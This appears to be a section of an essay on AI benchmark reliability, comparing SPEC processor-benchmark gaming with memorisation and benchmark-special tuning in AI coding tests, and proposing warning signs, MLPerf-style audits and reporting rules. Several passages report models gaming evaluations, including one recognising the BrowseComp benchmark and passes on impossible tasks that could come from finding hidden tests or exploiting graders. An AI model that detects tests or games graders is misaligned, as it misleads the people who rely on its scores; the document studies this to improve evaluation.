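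People may also need time to learn to use a tool, in which case the same model should become more useful as they practice. METR's returning developers had more practice by late 2025, but they also had better models, so the trial cannot separate the two effects. Epoch AI's trial does not address this question because nobody worked with the models. A company could investigate by keeping one group on an old model for several months and comparing its progress with that of a group that gets the new one, but few companies would want to hold their staff back for that long.

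### Gains outside the benchmarks

Some of the best evidence for real progress comes from problems nobody had solved, because a model can't have memorised their solutions. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving problems with no known fast method. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

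Other fields have had similar results. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on the hardest level of the maths benchmark FrontierMath. The model had already helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems by then, so dismissing the score as the product of tuning would have meant missing a real advance.

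These successes show what models can do at their best. They are much weaker evidence of how often models succeed, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom count the ones they don't. A model that solved one open problem in every two hundred would still make news, but that success rate would be far too low for routine work such as accounting. Mathematics is also among the subjects that developers have worked on hardest, so although the proofs rule out memory as an explanation, they don't show that models have improved as much at other work, such as graphic design.

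Games offer a broader check, because a new game gives models less to remember. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty within six months. The game is nearly ten years old, so Epoch AI also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% at the original's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players win about 95% of their runs at it, but a model that only remembered advice about the original would probably have done much worse.

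Audits of coding benchmarks by OpenAI and others found that faulty tests can also hide progress. Mollick used Fable 5.2 before its release and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), judged it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He found its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors. This is one person's impression, and such impressions can be wrong, as when developers in METR's study misjudged their own gains. But a person can notice qualities in work that no test was written to score.

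In most of these comparisons, newer models did better real work than older ones, as their benchmark scores would suggest. The size of the gain is much less certain. If a coding score rises from 40% to 80% and maintainers would accept half the passing patches throughout, the share of usable patches rises from 20% to 40%. The score is then twice too high at both dates but correctly shows a doubling. If maintainers would accept half the passing patches at first and only 30% later, the share of usable patches rises only from 20% to 24%, and most of the apparent gain is false. METR's study gives weak evidence that the share of patches maintainers would accept has been rising more slowly than test scores.

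## Which warning signs come early, and which SPEC rules fit AI

Trials on real work often finish too late to help a buyer decide. Most of the misleading measures in the earlier sections showed public signs of trouble much sooner. The organisations responsible for those measures then took from three months to about a decade to act.

### From first sign to official response

The dates are clearest for the three latest cases. SPEC (2023) gives a date of 17 January for one of the results it later marked for the xalancbmk optimisation, so the unusual ratio was public by about then. SPEC added its notes in the week of 9 February 2024, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). In a May blog post, the computer scientist Reiter (2025) warned that AI developers were gaming even well-designed tests such as SWE-bench. For SWE-Bench Pro, Ganhotra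 points to the April 2026 launch of GPT-5.5, when OpenAI added a note to its score saying that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

| Case | First public sign | What people could see | Official response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 | 2000 | An Intel executive conceded that a Pentium III would be faster at the same clock speed | March 2004: Intel announced model numbers | 3 to 4 years |
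| matrix300 | After October 1989 | One ratio several times higher than the others | January 1992: SPEC left it out of the new suite | At most 2¼ years |
| 179.art | 2001 | One program several times as fast with a new compiler | 2006: SPEC left it out of the new suite | About 5 years |
| 462.libquantum | After the suite's release in 2006 | One ratio climbing into the thousands | June 2017: SPEC replaced it | Up to 11 years |
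| 523.xalancbmk | By January 2023 | One unusually high ratio with Intel's compiler | February 2024: SPEC marked the results | At least a year |
| SWE-bench Verified | May 2025 | A warning that developers were gaming SWE-bench | February 2026: OpenAI stopped reporting scores | Almost 10 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | April 2026 | A note about memorisation beside a score | July 2026: OpenAI withdrew its recommendation | 3 months |

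These delays are approximate, and the first sign did not necessarily prompt the response. Intel changed its labels once clock speed had begun to hinder laptop sales. The note on SWE-Bench Pro concerned memorisation, but OpenAI withdrew its recommendation mainly because of broken tasks. In the xalancbmk case, the people involved may have acted well before buyers heard about the problem. ServeTheHome noticed that version 2023.2.3 of Intel's compiler no longer had the optimisation, and suspected that somebody had found the problem long before SPEC added its notes.

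The delays were shorter in the AI cases, but AI benchmarks are also used for much less time. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it, and Reiter's warning had been public for more than half of that time. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about seven points a month, so even a three-month delay allowed about 20 points of apparent progress. SPEC's 2017 suites were in service for more than nine years, so a delay of about a year was less serious.

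### Five warning signs compared

| Sign | Earliest it can appear | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump on one item | With the first published result | Almost nothing if results for each item are public | Very common |
| Disagreement with related tests | Once a model has scores on several tests | Very low | Common among similar top models |
| Success on tasks that should be impossible | On the first run, if someone has identified the tasks | High at first, then low | Rare |
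| Drop on fresh items | After weeks or months of writing new items | Moderate to high | Common without a control group |
| Gap in real use | After months or years | Highest | Common if read as a sign of tuning |

A jump in the score on one item is the easiest warning sign to check and probably the most misleading. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* cites an estimate by Michael Larabel of Phoronix that the xalancbmk optimisation raised Intel's speed score by 9% and its rate score by about 4%. With ten programs in each suite, xalancbmk would have become about 2.4 times as fast in the speed suite and 1.5 times as fast in the rate suite. IBM's new compiler made matrix300 more than nine times as fast. Anyone who investigated the largest jump first would have found that it came from cache blocking, a real improvement, and might never have got to xalancbmk.

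Five SPEC programs had well-known score jumps: matrix300, eqntott, 179.art, libquantum and xalancbmk. SPEC ruled against the compiler only for xalancbmk, and Intel corrected its own scores for eqntott. Less famous jumps probably involved cheating even less often. The matrix300 jump wasn't cheating, but the overall score was still too high for most buyers.

Evaluators can rarely use this sign on single AI tasks, because one task out of 500 moves the score by only 0.2 points, but they can look at groups of tasks. *Emerging trends* (Church and Alonso, 2024), a paper based on a talk by SPEC co-founder John Mashey, gives an example from SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. The top model in 2021, ERNIE 3.0, scored 90.6 overall, against 89.8 for people, although people did better on four of the tasks.

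Mashey found that the model's lead over people depended on an outlier. On one of two measures for a reading task called MultiRC, the model scored 63.2 and people scored 51.9. Without that task, people lead by 93.1 to 92.7. If only that measure is dropped, the model still leads by 92.2 to 91.7. The claim that machines had overtaken people was therefore fragile, but one outlier neither confirms nor refutes it.

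Disagreement between related tests is almost as easy to check. Evtikhiev, writing for the software company JetBrains, describes a case that is unusually clear because the researchers knew what they had trained the models on. The models improved dramatically on the exact tasks they had trained on, but often did no better on other benchmarks or on slightly different tasks in the same codebase. Outsiders seldom know what a developer trained on, so it may seem to them that tests disagree about the top models only because those models are close in ability.

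Success on tasks that should be impossible is the warning sign that best balances speed and reliability. GPT-5.2 passed 31 such tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and anyone who knew which tasks were impossible could have run the same check the day the benchmark came out. A few passes prove little, because a model can guess. If a test has 20 of these tasks, and a model that doesn't know the answers has a 5% chance of guessing the missing detail in each, it would pass one on average and four or more only about 1.6% of the time.

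Finding the tasks takes the most work, though AI auditors may reduce it. The agent in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* checks each task for gaps in the specification, hidden dependencies on the software environment and weak grading. Benchmark makers could also plant impossible tasks, but these would detect a different problem. They would depend on unpublished details that a model could not have memorized, so a pass would suggest that the model had found the hidden tests or exploited a flaw in the grader.

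A drop in scores on fresh items takes longer to establish, and most of the drop on the new ImageNet photographs occurred because they were harder. Evaluators can sometimes avoid writing new items by comparing scores on existing problems that closely resemble the training data with scores on those that don't. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for two older coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and found a gap of 32% to 62.5% in models' performance between the most and least similar problems. This check requires access to the training data, and the familiar problems may also have been easier.

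The last warning sign to appear is a gap between a model's test scores and its performance in real use. This gap costs the most to detect, and it rarely shows whether anyone tuned the model to the test. Evaluators can use published scores to decide which models and tests to examine, then save new test questions and trials on real work for cases where the answer would change a decision.

### Language models as general-purpose processors

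Church and Alonso think AI evaluators should learn from SPEC because foundation models, which developers train once and sell for many uses, resemble general-purpose processors. In 1969 the calculator company Busicom hired Intel to design 12 chips. Designing a chip was very expensive, so Intel built one programmable processor, the 4004, that could do all 12 jobs and many others. Training a large model is expensive too, and customers adapt it to their own work with prompts or further training. In both cases, the evaluator has to predict how well the product will do unknown work for unknown users.

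They admire SPEC for making long-run comparisons possible. They say that processors became 50,000 times as fast over 40 years, and that nobody can make a similar statement about language model quality. The processor figure is less certain than it looks, because SPEC has no formula for converting scores between suites, so someone had to link the growth rates of several periods.

For AI, they propose dividing a model's score on each task by the human score, then combining the ratios with the geometric mean. This would answer Mashey's complaint that SuperGLUE averages measures with different units. But percentages, unlike SPEC ratios, have a ceiling. People scored 100 on two SuperGLUE tasks, so no model could get a ratio above 1 on those. On one MultiRC measure, a perfect model would get 1.93. The combined score would therefore give models the most room to gain on tasks where people score lowest.

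The ceiling also makes SPEC's 1.75% threshold hard to apply. A relative gain of 1.75% is 0.7 points for a model that scores 40%, but about 1.7 points for one that scores 96%, which would mean eliminating more than two fifths of its remaining failures.

SPEC measures how an optimisation affects other programs by running them with and without it. AI developers can test a model's tools, prompt or reasoning setting the same way. They usually cannot remove one batch of training examples from a finished model, because training mixes the batch's effects with those of the other training data. To measure what the batch did, they have to train another version without it.

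Keeping the test secret also matters more for AI. SPEC gives every tester the source code and data for its programs, and a compiler maker who wants to exploit them generally has to build something into the compiler that a rival might find. A language model can pick up answers from the public web without its developer knowing. But a reader commenting on ServeTheHome's report suggested that compilers also drift towards particular programs, because their makers test every new version on the same ones.

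No organisation has the powers over AI capability tests that SPEC has over processor benchmarks. Developers choose which scores to announce, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists fragmented tests and missing safeguards for fairness and freshness among the field's structural flaws. Church and Alonso want a body like SPEC to maintain the tests. They recount that when the press asked Mashey about letting competitors police themselves, he replied that nobody is better than a competitor at keeping other competitors from cheating.

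Competitors can police one another only if they can see what the others are doing. Motorola found the bug in Intel's compiler after Intel handed over the compiled program. AI companies rarely show competitors their training data, so they could police one another's test runs much better than one another's training.

### MLPerf's rules

The closest counterpart to SPEC in AI is MLCommons, an industry group that runs the MLPerf benchmarks. These measure how fast computers train or run AI models, and many of their rules resemble SPEC's. The first rules for running models (MLPerf, 2019) forbid systems from detecting a benchmark and behaving differently, and forbid submitters from building in any information about the test data.

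In MLPerf's stricter division, all submitters must use an equivalent model, generally without retraining it. They may store the model's parameters less precisely to make it run faster, but the description of how they do this must be far smaller than the resulting parameters. This makes it hard to hide a different model in the method.

Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, explains how auditors check results. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, gets access to the machine and reruns some of the tests, normally allowing a difference of up to 2%. To check whether the software is returning stored answers, the auditor can ask the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. The damaged model should run at about the same speed but give bad answers. If its answers are still good, they probably did not come from the model. The company must also make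 a reasonable case that its software can speed up other models, or the same model with different dimensions.

MLPerf does its main review before publication. Competitors can inspect all the code and results before the public sees them, and every company has to review at least one other submission. In the sample schedule, objections are due a week after submission, and results come out 26 days after submission. Companies can vote on their own entries, but a two-thirds vote can exclude a deceptive one. Members can still object after publication if correcting the fault would lower the result by more than 5%. Rivals could challenge a jump like the one on xalancbmk before any buyer saw it. But the committee keeps its deliberations confidential and its decisions set no precedent, so outsiders learn less from a dispute than they did from SPEC's notes.

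MLPerf can enforce these rules because its stricter division fixes the model and the required accuracy, then measures speed. A capability test, however, measures the model itself. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp without being programmed to, so a ban on benchmark detection would have to cover learned behaviour as well as code written by engineers. A strict ban on information about the test data would disqualify nearly every model from tests built on public code. Evaluators would do better to measure how much that information raised the score.

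MLCommons also controls how companies describe their results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to call a score unverified if MLCommons has not reviewed it. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing any unofficial result from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety test for AI systems. This ban gives MLCommons firm control over AILuminate results, but it could also stop an independent researcher from publishing a result that contradicts the official one, so labelling unreviewed scores seems the better rule for capability tests.

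### Reporting rules and the audit trail

SPEC's reporting rules fit AI better than its rules on compilers, because evaluators can apply most of them without looking inside a model. SPEC treats a published result as a declaration that others can obtain the same performance, so customers must be able to get the components used in the test. An AI leaderboard could likewise require companies to submit the version they sell. That rule would have prevented a version that customers could not use from getting a high rating on Chatbot Arena.

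SPEC's separate base and peak scores would also suit AI benchmarks. Testers would give every model the same scaffold, time and reasoning limit for the base score, and let each developer choose its own for the peak score. Reporting the two separately on SWE-Bench Pro would have made it harder to mistake GPT-5's gain from new settings for progress.

Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would record how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which details the tests require but the instructions omit, and what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks. It would also state the remaining uncertainty and give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

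The second score, which counts only the sound tasks, would be only slightly less precise. If OpenAI's engineers were right about SWE-Bench Pro, 482 of its 731 public tasks were sound. For a model that solves 80%, the standard error rises from about 1.5 points on the full set to 1.8 on the sound tasks. Publishing both scores would also let readers judge how much the faults affected each model's score.

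Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose the test's contents or how it had checked the tasks. Outsiders could not verify the gain, and OpenAI gave no results for competitors' models.

The owner of a public benchmark could start an audit trail without any developer's cooperation, so this is probably the easiest of these reforms to adopt. But the trail would document only the test, not how anyone trained the model. It would also need regular updates, since OpenAI's reviewers later found faults in SWE-bench Verified that the first screening had missed.

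### A hypothetical benchmark-special test for training

SPEC bans optimisations that are too narrowly tuned to its benchmarks. To see what a similar rule for AI training would involve, suppose a developer trains two versions of a model that are identical except that one gets 20,000 extra coding exercises. The exercises raise the score on a public test of 500 tasks from 70% to 78%, and the score on tasks written independently of the test from 60% to 60.5%. A competitor complains that the exercises mainly fit the model to the public test.

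Under an AI version of test A, an investigator would search the exercises for the public tasks, their solutions and close rewordings. Finding any of these would count heavily against the developer. The investigator would also ask how the developer chose the exercises. SPEC lets testers try many compiler options and keep the best, but an AI rule should probably be stricter about trying many sets of exercises and keeping the one with the highest test score, because each score reveals some information about the answers.

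For test B, the rule would have to specify how large a gain on independent tasks is enough. Suppose the two versions get different results on 10% of these tasks. If the true gain is 0.5 points, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of showing that it falls short of the required gain, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

7.84 × 0.10 ÷ (required gain − 0.005)²

with the required gain written as a fraction.

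| Required gain on independent tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 1.05 points (SPEC's 1.75%, applied to a score of 60%) | About 26,000 |
| 2 points (a quarter of the public gain) | About 3,500 |
| 4 points (half of the public gain) | About 640 |

SPEC needs only ten runs with the method on and ten with it off because a program's running time usually varies little between runs. Pass-or-fail results are much noisier. With 500 independent tasks, the 95% interval around the 0.5-point gain would run from about −2.3 to 3.3 points, so the investigator could not rule out either a small loss or a useful gain.

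Half the public gain is therefore the most practical of these margins, though still demanding. Running each task ten times would help if much of the variation came from luck. If half of it did, the investigator would need about 350 tasks instead of 640.

Chance in training also affects the scores. If it gives each version's score a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the two versions has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. An investigator could accept that for a 4-point margin, but for a 2-point margin the developer would have to train several pairs of versions.

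The exercises could miss the margin without being a benchmark special, because the public test might contain many bugs from Django and the exercises might have taught the model Django. To check, the investigator should collect a separate set of new Django bugs. If the exercises add 6 points there, the gain is real but narrow, as with matrix300. If they add only half a point too, the case looks more like xalancbmk. The models that Evtikhiev describes are also closer to xalancbmk.

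To reach a verdict, the investigator would need the exercises, both versions of the model and the result for every task. The developer could provide these under a non-disclosure agreement, as companies do for MLPerf audits, but must not see the independent tasks beforehand. Training a large model from scratch again would cost too much for most disputes. The developer could instead save a copy of the model late in training, just before adding the exercises, or repeat the comparison on a smaller model. The smaller model might respond differently to the exercises, so either side could dispute the result. The investigator would also need new tasks after a few cases, because developers would learn a little more about the old ones from each published score.
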